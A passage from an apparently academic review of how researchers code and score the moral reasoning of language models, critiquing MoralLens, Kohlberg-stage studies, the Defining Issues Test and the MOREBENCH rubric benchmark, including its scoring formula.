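In the equal cases, models could have justified a choice by life expectancy or social contribution, but the more capable models relied on these grounds less, relative to equality and chance. This finding describes the models' reasons without attributing a moral theory to the models.

### Which theory does a ground belong to?

Different moral theories can appeal to the same ground, as Kierans and colleagues showed with harm. This is a problem for several of the assignments in MoralLens.

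The deontological label for "Save the vulnerable" is right if the reasoner thinks people have a duty to protect those who can't protect themselves. But the definition given to the judge model requires only that the reasoner prioritize the more vulnerable party. The reason could instead be about outcomes, since vulnerable people may lose more from the same injury. Some consequentialists, called prioritarians, go further and hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

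In one published example, the model saves two homeless people over two executives because the homeless people may lack the resources to recover from an injury. This reason is at least partly a prediction about who would fare worse, but "save the vulnerable" makes it count as deontological. "Save the weak, so that everyone might survive" also favours the weaker party, but it counts as consequentialist because it states an outcome. The same preference can therefore move the index up or down, depending on how much of its reasoning a model spells out.

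Two other assignments are doubtful as well:

- "Save whoever has contributed more in the past" counts as consequentialist, but past contributions don't change the outcome of saving someone. Repaying them is closer to Ross's duty of gratitude.
- "Treat everyone as morally equal" counts as deontological, but utilitarians also start from the equal worth of each person, and infer that five lives outweigh one. The study's own data fit this reading, because models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

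Moving a ground with share $s$ from one family to the other changes the index by $2s$. A ground that makes up 9 per cent of the total would therefore shift it by 0.18, about the difference Samway and colleagues found between reasons given before and after the verdict. Recalculating the index with each disputed ground moved to the other family would show whether a result still holds, and publishing the shares of all 16 grounds would let readers do this themselves.

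Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some grounds could be either consequentialist or deontological, depending on context. They add that their consequentialist grounds mostly represent act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, and leave out rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by whether it follows rules that produce good results. A rule utilitarian could also accept the ground about following the law, which the scheme counts as deontological.

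The judge model sometimes adds errors. In one published example, a model choosing between two criminals and two women describes its approach as utilitarian, finds no reason to prefer either group and picks the one mentioned first. The judge model labels the reasoning as equality and random choice, so the answer counts as entirely deontological. In another example, a model choosing between five men and five homeless people gives reasons that favour the group of higher social standing, but then saves the homeless people. The judge model is given only the reasons, yet it still lists "save the disadvantaged" among them.

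A researcher who sorts the entries on Ross's list by theory still faces the problem. *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant* points out that Ross combined duties to promote good things, such as pleasure and knowledge, with duties that hold whatever the consequences, such as keeping promises. An answer that appeals to beneficence gives a reason about outcomes, but Ross included beneficence on his list and wasn't a consequentialist. It is safer to report the grounds themselves and name a theory only when the answer explains why a ground matters.

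### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the grounds given by people and models without sorting them into categories. They selected 500 short items from ETHICS, a 2021 collection of moral test questions, with 100 each on commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three people from a pool of five judged each item and gave their reasons, as did seven models. Three of the models were frontier models at the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and the other four were smaller open models.

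The form of the reasons varied by topic. On commonsense items, annotators who judged an act wrong ticked one or more of Audi's ten principles. Each deontology item paired a duty with an excuse for not doing it. Annotators judged whether the excuse was reasonable and marked its main status as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. They could also tick principles if they treated the case as a moral one. On justice items, they chose one reason from options such as "deserved" and "not deserved". On utilitarianism and virtue items, they gave reasons in free text, which the study didn't code.

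Across all five topics, the frontier models matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items. To compare the reasons, Machidon and colleagues calculated each ground's share of all the grounds that a group gave. For group $G$, topic $p$ and ground $r$ from the list $R_p$,

$$P_G(r \mid p) = \frac{\text{count}_G(r,p)}{\sum_{r' \in R_p}\text{count}_G(r',p)}$$

They then averaged the absolute differences from the human shares, $P_H$:

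$$\text{Deviation}(G,p) = \frac{1}{|R_p|}\sum_{r \in R_p}\left|P_G(r \mid p) - P_H(r \mid p)\right|$$

On commonsense items, harm made up 41.3 per cent of the principles that people ticked and 34.7 per cent of those that frontier models ticked. For respectfulness, the figures were 18.4 and 25.7 per cent. These two differences add $(0.066 + 0.073)/10 \approx 0.014$ to the deviation. Because the formula divides by the number of principles listed, including principles that nobody ticks makes the groups look more alike. The formula also compares only totals, so two groups could have identical shares while giving different reasons on every item.

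Jaccard overlap avoids this by comparing reasons item by item. For single-choice fields, the figure is the share of pairs that agree.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Deontology status (pairs agreeing) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
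| Justice reason (pairs agreeing) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

In one deontology item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says they don't have to because they stole the car. Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on the toll, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. The difference could matter if the driver instead claimed to have paid yesterday, because that excuse is also irrelevant but involves no theft.

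Machidon and colleagues conclude that models can agree with people's verdicts while expressing systematically different moral grounds. Low agreement between people weakens the evidence for this conclusion. On commonsense principles, two people overlapped by 0.420. Two annotators would overlap by 1/3 if each ticked harm and a different second principle, and by 1/2 if one of them ticked only harm. A person and a model overlapped by 0.350, which is 83 per cent of the human figure, and in the other rows the share is 85 to 89 per cent. By this measure, most of the difference between a person and a model also exists between two people.

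The paper replies that low overlap needn't be an annotation failure, because a harmful act may also be disrespectful or dishonest, and annotators can reasonably tick different principles. That is fair, but it applies equally to the overlap between people and models. The paper also replies that the differences in grounds aren't simply noise, because the annotators agreed well on verdicts (0.881). But its main argument is that agreement on verdicts doesn't imply agreement on grounds, and this must hold for the human annotators too.

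The shifts in particular grounds are better evidence, because random disagreement wouldn't move all the models in the same direction. On deontology items, the most common status was "irrelevant" among people (37.9 per cent) but "morally wrong" among both frontier models (57.0 per cent) and open models (55.8 per cent). The principle people ticked most often on these items was promise-keeping (26.9 per cent), which the models used much less.

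Even the shift in status could come partly from the form. An excuse can be irrelevant and also describe a wrong act, but annotators had to choose one status. People may have applied the field to the excuse, while the models applied it to the whole situation. Asking the two questions separately would show whether the difference comes from the moral grounds or from how the instructions were read.

The finding that the models resemble one another is also solid, at least for these prompts. Two frontier models overlapped far more on commonsense principles than two people did, so a user who consults a second model to check the first may get much the same reasons again.

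One could test the broader conclusion by treating each annotator like a model and measuring how far that person's shares deviate from those of the other four. If some annotators deviate as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro does, the models' profiles are within the human range. Five people is a small sample for this test, however, and all five had a broadly Central European background.

### Moral foundations as codes

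Moral Foundations Theory has five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice. Trager and colleagues coded virtues and vices separately in MFTCXplain, their collection of 3,000 tweets, because a tweet that condemns cruelty doesn't necessarily express care.

| Virtue | Vice | What the pair covers |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Protection and concern, or cruelty and indifference to suffering |
| Fairness | Cheating | Rights, reciprocity and rule-following, or exploitation and dishonesty |
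| Loyalty | Betrayal | Solidarity with a group, or abandoning it |
| Authority | Subversion | Respect for leaders and norms, or disobedience |
| Purity | Degradation | Cleanliness and modesty, or defilement and corruption |

Annotators first decided whether a tweet was moral at all, then listed its codes in order of salience and highlighted the words behind them.

On the Portuguese tweets, the only ones with two annotators, kappa was between 0.61 and 0.80 for care, harm, fairness, cheating, betrayal, authority and purity. It was above 0.80 for loyalty, subversion, degradation and the "non-moral" code. The Jaccard overlap of the highlighted words ranged from 0.55 to 0.63, so the annotators agreed fairly well on where they saw each moral appeal. But these scores were measured after the round of discussion. They show that two people can reach similar codings on short tweets, many of them hateful.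 Moral advice is longer and contains more than one side of an argument, so annotator agreement on it would need to be measured separately.

Trager and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini code the tweets. The models' F1 for moral categories ranged from 0.18 to 0.44, depending on the language and the prompt, compared with 0.61 to 0.84 for detecting hate speech. The scoring was lenient because an answer counted as correct if it matched any of the human codes. For English, Italian and Persian, however, the models were scored against a single annotator's codes, so some of their errors may be codes that a second annotator would have accepted.

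Some of the moral foundations hardly occur when they are used to code models' reasons. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a word list to count moral terms in models' explanations, and excluded sanctity (another name for purity) because its terms were so rare.

The moral foundations have no separate code for promises. Under the definitions in MFTCXplain, a coder could put a broken promise under cheating, because it is dishonest or violates reciprocity, or under betrayal, because it lets someone down. If Machidon and colleagues had coded their items this way, the broader categories would have hidden the difference they found over promise-keeping. Researchers who want to use the foundations to code moral advice should add a code for promises, or at least a rule about where they belong.

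### What a ground is worth, and whether the model accepts it

Counting grounds doesn't measure how much each one matters to the verdict. An answer might list three advantages of telling the sister and then advise silence because "you gave your word, and that settles it". A count would record three grounds for telling and one against. The ranking in MoralLens helps a little, but the judge model ranks grounds by their relevance to the reasoning as a whole, and a ground can be highly relevant without determining the verdict.

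Weights are easier to see when a model has to choose between grounds. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) takes seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory and compares them in all $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ pairs. Each case describes a military strike in which either choice of target would violate one of the two principles. The paper then tests whether the model's choices fit any ranking. If a model puts care above loyalty and loyalty above fairness, it should also put care above fairness. The sister example could be tested similarly by varying the size of the possible loss and recording when the advice changes from silence to telling. This would show how much weight the promise has in the model's verdicts, which may differ from its weight in the model's stated reasons.

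Most lists also fail to record whether a model accepts a ground or only raises it. In a published MoralLens example, a model choosing whether to save an elderly woman or an elderly man considers their future contributions and possible dependents but finds that it has no information about either. It saves the woman because, it writes, society has tended to put women first in such cases. The response is labelled with future contribution and dependents, although neither settled the choice, and the list has no label for the ground that did.

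Some schemes separate accepted grounds from rejected ones. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), for instance, has different codes for grounds that a model gives for its choice and grounds that it mentions but rejects.

A study's rules can also exclude opposing grounds altogether. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, annotators ticked principles for commonsense items only when they judged an act wrong, to explain why it was wrong. They could not record a reason in favour of that act, such as a promise, or any reason for judging an act permissible.

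Two extra fields would fix much of this. One records which option the ground favours, and the other what the answer does with it.

| Statement | Ground | Favours | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | Harm | Telling | Relied on |
| A4, with A5 | Promise | Silence | Said not to apply |
| B2 | Family loyalty | Telling | Relied on |
| B2 | Promise | Silence | Outweighed |

"Promise" now means something different in the two answers. If the user had promised the fiancé to keep quiet even if it cost the sister money, Answer A's reason for setting the promise aside would no longer hold, but Answer B's still would. The extra fields need their own codebook rules and agreement figures, because two coders who both find a promise in an answer may still disagree about whether it is treated as rejected or as outweighed.

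## Scoring answers by stage of moral development

Some researchers also want to rank a model's reasons from childish to mature, which a list of moral grounds does not do. They usually take the ranking from Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who began interviewing boys in Chicago about moral dilemmas in the 1950s. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz needs a drug for his wife, who is dying of cancer. The druggist charges ten times what the drug costs him, and Heinz can raise only half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug.

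Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have stolen the drug, then questioned each boy about his reasons. He sorted the reasons into six stages and believed that people move through them in a fixed order, though many never reach the last ones. The summary below draws on Crain's *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1985) and Snarey and Samuelson's *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (2014).

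| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience | Authorities allow it and won't punish it | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2. Exchange | It serves one's own interests or is a fair deal | His wife might return the favour some day |
| 3. Good relationships | It shows good motives and meets the expectations of people close by | No husband should sit back and watch his wife die |
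| 4. Social order | It upholds the laws and duties that keep society going | If everyone broke the law for a good reason, there would be chaos |
| 5. Social contract and rights | It respects rights that any society ought to protect | Her right to live comes before his property |
| 6. Universal principles | It follows principles that everyone could accept, whatever their position | Even the druggist would put life first if he might find himself in her place |

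Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the middle two conventional and the last two postconventional. A postconventional reasoner judges a society's rules by standards that don't depend on that society.

### Scoring an interview by hand

The verdict doesn't affect the score. Most children at stage 1 say that Heinz was wrong to steal, but a child who says he may steal because "he won't get punished" is also at stage 1. Moral vocabulary doesn't determine the stage either. Crain notes that people at stage 4 often speak of a "right to life", but they base it on the authority of their society or religion, whereas someone at stage 5 tries to work out what any society should value.

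Kohlberg distinguished the structure of an answer, which is its pattern of thinking, from its content, which is the particular beliefs and values in it. The scorer has to look past the content. For example, two people may both care about the law, but one who worries about it because of jail is at stage 2, and one who thinks society would collapse without laws is at stage 4.

Short answers rarely show this much, so the interviewer asks follow-up questions, such as whether Heinz violated the druggist's rights and how a judge should sentence him. In the sister example, "she could lose her savings" might express a brother's affection (stage 3) or the view that people have a right to know what they are signing (stage 5). Answer B's "family comes before a promise to an outsider" looks like stage 3, but its author might add that society depends on strong families, which is closer to stage 4.

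The scoring manual that Anne Colby and Kohlberg published in 1987 sets out 17 steps. According to Elm and Weber's *Measuring Moral Judgment* (1994), the scorer breaks the interview into separate judgments, matches each one to a standard judgment in the manual, and then combines the matches into a stage score. Elm and Weber report that the method's reliability correlations are well within accepted limits. However, a correlation between scorers is weaker evidence than exact agreement, because it would be perfect even if one scorer placed everyone a full stage above the other.

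The manual went through several versions, and the changes affected the results. Kohlberg came to think his first manual relied too much on content. Early studies that followed the same people for years had also found some who seemed to skip stages or move backwards. He and his colleagues developed a stricter manual using interviews with seven of the original boys, then tried it on 51 others they had interviewed repeatedly over 20 years. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and about 6 per cent showed signs of moving backwards. This is better evidence than a simple rescoring would have been, because the manual was tested on boys whose interviews had not been used to develop it.

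The stricter manual also gave people lower scores. Stage 4 had been dominant by age 16 under the old scoring, but under the new scoring it became dominant only once the boys had reached their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 was never common. Kohlberg dropped stage 6 from the manual because few people reasoned at it consistently and his dilemmas didn't separate it from stage 5. Scorers now record both as stage 5.

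### Objections to the ranking

There is fairly good evidence that the stages come in order. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001), 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students sorted statements by moral sophistication, and their rankings supported Kohlberg's order. The best-known objections are to the further claim that each stage is morally better than the last, which does not follow from people passing through the stages in order.

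The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg ranked abstract principle highest and so penalized people who consider how a decision affects relationships. To address this, *The moral justification scale* uses six short cases to measure care and justice as separate orientations. Elm and Weber cite several studies that found general support for applying Kohlberg's theory to both sexes. Those findings counter the charge that Kohlberg's scale is unfair to women, but not the charge that it undervalues care. On his scale, a model that advised the brother out of concern for his sister's marriage would still score below one that cited her rights.

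Culture raises a similar problem. Snarey and Samuelson report that researchers have found the first four stages in virtually all cultural groups, and some postconventional reasoning in all complex societies with developed education systems. But they also report that non-Western groups use genuine ethical principles that are missing from Kohlberg's theory and manual. A scorer who can only match answers to the manual may place such principles too low.

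Other critics doubt that stated reasons drive moral judgment at all, since intuition and emotion may come first. Stages do have some relation to behaviour, however. Crain summarizes a review of 75 studies that found an overall link between moral thought and action but concluded that other variables must also matter.

### Choosing reasons instead of giving them

James Rest, another psychologist, avoided hand scoring with the Defining Issues Test. It presents a dilemma with 12 ready-made considerations, most of them typical of a particular stage. People rate how important each one is and then rank the top four. The main result, the P-score, measures how much weight they put on postconventional considerations. If $S_i$ is 1 when the consideration ranked $i$-th belongs to stage 5 or 6, and 0 otherwise, the score for one dilemma is

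$$P = 10\sum_{i=1}^{4}(5-i)\,S_i$$

A person whose first and third choices are postconventional scores $10 \times (4+2) = 60$.

Recognizing a good reason is easier than producing one, so people tend to look more advanced on Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT) than in Kohlberg's interview, and the two results can't be compared directly. Rest also expected some people to choose whatever sounded impressive, so he included lofty statements that mean nothing. Researchers discard the answers of people who rank too many of these highly. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* defends Rest's approach by arguing that people have limited insight into their own thinking, so their explanations are poor evidence of how they think.

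*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to seven models that are now several generations old. It used five of Rest's dilemmas and four new ones, and varied the order of the options. GPT-3 averaged 29.84, slightly below the 30.56 expected from random ranking, and often chose statements 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content. GPT-4 averaged 55.68, within the range of 53 to 63 that surveys report for graduate students. The comparison with people is loose, because four of the nine dilemmas were new and the researchers themselves had assigned the statements in those four to stages. Scores also varied widely by dilemma. The test shows which reasons a model picks from a list, so it is little help in coding the reasons a model writes.

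### Thirteen models in the top two stages

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scored written reasoning from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, on six classic dilemmas: Heinz, a trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered each dilemma under three prompts, one asking for a direct answer, one for step-by-step reasoning and one for an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. A judge model assigned one of Kohlberg's stages to each of more than 600 answers.

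| Stage | Models' answers | "Typical human" figure in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86 per cent of the answers. The models' averages ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B, and even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. The prompts made no significant difference.

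Kasat and colleagues call their interpretation "moral ventriloquism". They propose that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning from their training, without the development that produces it in people. Developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, and raters tend to reward talk of rights, dignity and universal principles. The researchers consider their strongest evidence to be that some models pair a high-stage justification with a lower-stage choice.

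The paper's figures are inconsistent about how lopsided the distribution is. A chart of results by model shows stage 4 answers from only two models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11 per cent each. If every model gave the same number of answers, that would put around 98 per cent in stages 5 and 6, not 86 per cent. Either figure supports the general finding, but 86 per cent shouldn't be quoted as a precise result.

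### Three judges with similar averages

To check the scoring, Kasat and colleagues compared three judge models. GPT-4 gave an average stage of 5.42, Claude Sonnet 5.47 and Llama-3 5.35. The researchers describe this as high agreement between judges, but similar averages don't show that the judges gave the same answers the same stage. Suppose two judges score four answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
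|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Judge Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The averages and the spread are identical, but the judges disagree about every answer. Cohen's kappa is -1, the lowest possible value here. Judges who assigned stages at random, in the proportions the study reports, would agree on about 41 per cent of answers.

The reported standard deviations, 0.28 to 0.34, seem too small to describe scores for single answers. If every score is a whole number, an average of 5.42 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.49. The reported figures therefore probably describe averages over groups of answers, which would hide disagreement about single answers.

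No human scored any of the answers, and the researchers say that future work should add this check. It matters more here than in most coding studies, because a judge model could easily make the mistake that Kohlberg warned scorers against, and take the phrase "right to life" as proof of stage 5. The procedure had no follow-up questions to expose such a mistake. (Written answers aren't the difficulty in themselves. Elm and Weber describe a comparison in which managers reached the same stages in writing as in spoken interviews.)

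Researchers could test the judges by adapting Rest's idea of meaningless items. They could write stage 3 and stage 4 answers, add language about rights and dignity without changing the reasoning, and see whether the scores rise. Scorers trained on the manual could rate the same answers without knowing which had been altered.

The split between stages 5 and 6 is especially doubtful, since Kohlberg gave up trying to score it from this kind of dilemma. Nearly all the differences between models are between these two stages. Larger models score slightly higher, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but it mostly concerns a distinction that the manual for scoring people's answers no longer makes.

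### Consistency across dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model, and take it to mean that models reason almost identically whatever the dilemma. Their appendix defines the coefficient with models as the subjects and dilemmas as the raters, in a version that can be written

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_E}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

Here $MS_B$ reflects the differences between the models' averages, $k$ is the number of dilemmas, and $MS_E$ is the variation left after removing each model's average and each dilemma's average. The formula removes the differences between dilemmas, so they can't lower the coefficient. Suppose three models score 3, 4 and 5 on one dilemma and 4, 5 and 6 on another. The coefficient is 1 even though every model has changed stage, because the gaps between the models are the same on both dilemmas.

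The coefficient could not be calculated if every model gave a stage 5 answer to everything, because there would be no differences between models and the formula would become 0/0. A high value thus means that the models differ from one another in a stable way. This definition yields one coefficient for the whole group, not one per model, but another chart uses a different version, and its caption describes DeepSeek V3.1's value as notably low.

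The average stages for each dilemma are better evidence that the scores change little with the subject. They range from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, a difference of a third of a stage. But two answers at the same stage can give quite different reasons. For example, an appeal to a patient's right to the truth and an appeal to a hungry person's right to food could both be stage 5.

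Kohlberg expected people to be consistent, because he thought of a stage as a general way of thinking, so consistency isn't necessarily a sign of imitation. In his data, people scored at their dominant stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas. DeepSeek R1, with an average of 5.33 and no answers below stage 5, was also at its dominant stage two-thirds of the time. Merging stages 5 and 6, as the later manual does, would put all of R1's answers in one category and make it much more uniform than people. The comparison therefore depends on the boundary between stages 5 and 6, which neither the interview nor the judges have been shown to measure.

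### The human figures

The human column in the study's table has no clear source. Kasat and colleagues name the 2018 Moral Machine experiment as their reference distribution, and in the appendix they also cite "the broader moral development literature". The experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. It recorded their choices but not their reasons, so it can't supply a distribution of Kohlberg's stages. The paper's reference list contains no study that scored people by stage.

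The general contrast between models and people is probably still right. Crain reports that most urban middle-class adults in the United States reach stage 4 and that a small percentage use some stage 5 reasoning. But the human percentages depend on the scoring manual, and the latest one has no stage 6, so scoring with it could not put 5 per cent of people at that stage. Any precise measure of the distance between models and people is uncertain for the same reason.

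### Justifications that don't match choices

Across all the models, the stage of the justification was strongly associated with the choice (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). In some models, however, justifications at stage 5 or 6 accompanied choices expected of someone at stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch a logical inconsistency. It was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

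In Kohlberg's theory, people at any stage can approve or disapprove of the theft, and scorers assign a stage only from the reasons given. The method section gives no rule for assigning stages to choices, but the charts divide choices into rule-breaking and rule-following, and one of them labels rule-breaking as the principled option. However, people at stage 5 don't generally favour breaking laws, and a model can give a postconventional reason for following a rule, as when it tells the doctor to be honest because patients have a right to the truth.

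The same thing could happen in the sister example. A model might advise the brother to keep quiet because everyone should be able to rely on a promise, whoever made it. This is a principled argument for following an ordinary rule, so coding the choice as conventional would create a mismatch. The study's charts also suggest that the choice depends on the dilemma, since nearly all models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in the doctor's case. A model would be truly inconsistent if its justification supported one option and it then chose the other, which can be detected without coding stages.

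### The replies, and the problem of circularity

Kasat and colleagues argue that their judges' scores aren't simply inflated, but their three reasons are weak. They cite the consistency across dilemmas, but judges who reward lofty language would give high scores on every dilemma. They also note that three different judges agree, but the evidence for this consists of averages. Finally, they point out that the mismatch compares two parts of the same answer, the justification and the choice. Inflation could still produce this mismatch by raising the stage of the justification while leaving the code for the choice unchanged.

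A deeper problem, which they also acknowledge, is that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to say. The scoring and the training may therefore favor the same answers, which could make the interpretation circular. As a partial control they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they say had less moral training. It has a sparser moral vocabulary and lower stage scores. But its average of 5.33 is above that of Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size, and equal to DeepSeek R1's. All 13 models had some form of further training after they learned to predict text. Comparing a model before and after that further training would test the training's influence more directly.

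On familiar dilemmas, models of very different sizes write answers that other models classify as postconventional, and the subject and the prompt make little difference. This supports a conclusion only about the models' language. The models may partly be recalling published answers, since textbooks have printed sample answers to the Heinz dilemma for each stage for decades. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which asked models to place their own reasoning on Kohlberg's scale, likewise treats the results as self-description and suggests that high placements may reflect skill with the language of rights.

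It is still unclear whether the models lack genuine moral reasoning. Their failure to match the human pattern, which centres on stage 4, is weak evidence that they are only imitating it, and a stage 6 score is also weak evidence of understanding. Kasat and colleagues expected genuine moral reasoning to vary with model size and to approach the human pattern. But models have no childhood, and there is no obvious reason why one that reasoned well should resemble the average adult or pass through the stages on the way.

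## Scoring reasoning against rubrics written by experts

Researchers who use rubrics score each dilemma with its own checklist, whereas Kohlberg's scorers apply one scale to every dilemma. An expert reads the dilemma and lists what good reasoning about it should contain and avoid. Each entry is a rubric criterion, a single yes-or-no requirement with a weight for its importance. A person or a judge model then decides whether the reasoning meets each criterion, without having to judge its overall quality, and the weighted answers add up to a score. In principle, a response can score well whichever verdict it reaches.

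### Three criteria for the sister example

A short rubric for the sister example could look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies what the sister could lose if she signs without knowing | +3 | Yes | No |
| Explains how the promise to the fiancé bears on the decision | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Treats the debts as certain, without considering that the user may be mistaken | -2 | Yes | Yes |

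When a criterion has a negative weight, a "no" earns the points. Answer A earns 5 of the 7 available points (71 per cent) and Answer B earns 2 (29 per cent). Answer B's "yes" is debatable, because ranking family above a promise is barely an explanation. A stricter judge would mark it "no", and Answer B would score 0.

The choice of criteria matters even more. Suppose the expert adds "Considers what the user owes his sister as a brother", with a weight of +3. Answer B meets this criterion and Answer A doesn't, so both now earn 5 of 10 points. One reasonable addition has removed a gap of 42 percentage points. In a longer rubric, each criterion affects the score less, but answers still earn points for the considerations that the rubric's author happened to think of.

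### A thousand scenarios and 23,018 criteria

The main benchmark of this kind is *MOREBENCH*, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in October 2025. It has 1,000 scenarios. In 58.6 per cent of them a person needs advice, and in the rest an AI system has to decide for itself. The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates. The experts wrote 20 to 49 criteria for each scenario, 23,018 in all, with weights from -3 to +3. A second expert edited each rubric, and the research team then reviewed it.

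In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on for the sake of medical research. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness, and Maya, the team's physiologist, thinks she can monitor him. The rubric has 20 criteria, and the table gives one from each of the benchmark's five dimensions.

| Dimension | Share of all criteria | Criterion from the expedition rubric (shortened) | Weight |
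|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | 38.6% | Weighs research success against a colleague's well-being | +3 |
| Logical process | 24.2% | Considers that illness in the strongest climber could signal danger for others | +3 |
| Helpful outcome | 16.1% | States clearly whether to push on or turn back | +3 |
| Clear process | 13.1% | Identifies that Alex is the strongest climber | +2 |
| Harmless outcome | 7.9% | Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | -3 |

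The dimensions overlap. The expert filed noting that Alex is the strongest climber under clear process, though it also looks like identifying a fact. Experts were told to pick one dimension even where several fit, so scores for single dimensions are less trustworthy than the overall score.

Adding up points also lets good marks make up for a terrible one. The instructions reserve -3 for errors that make a response actively harmful or invalidate its reasoning. The absolute values of the weights in the expedition rubric add up to 51. A response that met every positive criterion but also recommended leaving Alex behind would lose 3 of those points and score 94 out of 100.

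### Agreement between the experts and the judge

To choose a judge model, Chiu and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 respond to 100 scenarios. Two experts marked whether each response met each criterion, and one expert's marks, picked at random, served as the reference for 7,176 decisions. The researchers scored each candidate judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". They calculated it separately for the advice scenarios, the AI scenarios and each of the three models, then took the lowest of the five results, so that a judge with a good average but poor results on one model would not score well.

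GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.46, but judging with it cost $156. The researchers chose GPT-oss-120b, an open model that scored 76.29 and cost $1.91. The human expert's lowest result was 72.87, so GPT-oss-120b matched the reference slightly better than a second person did.

However, the published figures for human agreement are inconsistent. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for the experts, which it calls excellent, and an overall macro-F1 of 74.94%. When two coders say "yes" equally often, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus 1, which here gives about 0.50. The two figures may describe different sets of labels, or 0.75 may be the F1 mislabelled as kappa. If 0.50 is right, the experts agreed only moderately on whether a response met a criterion, even though the instructions required every criterion to be objective.

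### A sign error in the scoring formula

*MOREBENCH* prints this formula for the score of a response to scenario $i$:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{sgn}(p_{ij})\, r_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_j |p_{ij}|}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and -1 if it doesn't. Multiplying a weight by its own sign makes it positive, so the formula rewards a response for meeting any criterion, even one with a negative weight. In the sister example, Answer A meets all three criteria and would get a perfect score of $(3+2+2)/7 = 1$. If it were more careful and allowed that the user might be mistaken about the debts, its score would drop to $(3+2-2)/7 \approx 0.43$.

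The accompanying text describes the opposite rule, under which meeting a negative criterion lowers the score, and the appendix refers back to the formula without correcting it. A version that fits the text uses $m_{ij}$, which is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 otherwise:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{p_{ij}>0} p_{ij}\, m_{ij} + \sum_{p_{ij}<0} |p_{ij}|\,(1-m_{ij})}{\sum_j |p_{ij}|}$$

The published results almost certainly follow this second version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported score is 36.1, but the printed formula would give it a negative score because it satisfied only about a third of the criteria or fewer in four of the five dimensions. A later reanalysis by Zhu and Lazar also describes the original rule as giving credit for a "yes" on positive criteria and a "no" on negative ones. Anyone reusing the benchmark should still test the released code on a made-up response first.

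Even under the corrected rule, an empty response would score about 10, because negative criteria carry about 10 per cent of the total weight.

### Results by model and dimension

The researchers scored 14 models on the 500 public scenarios, using thinking traces and final responses. The table shows seven of these models, and its five dimension columns give scores for the traces.

| Model | Trace, overall | Identifying | Clear | Logical | Helpful | Harmless | Final response, overall |
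|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 70.3 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 84.2 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 56.2 | 51.1 | 39.2 | 82.9 | 63.4 |
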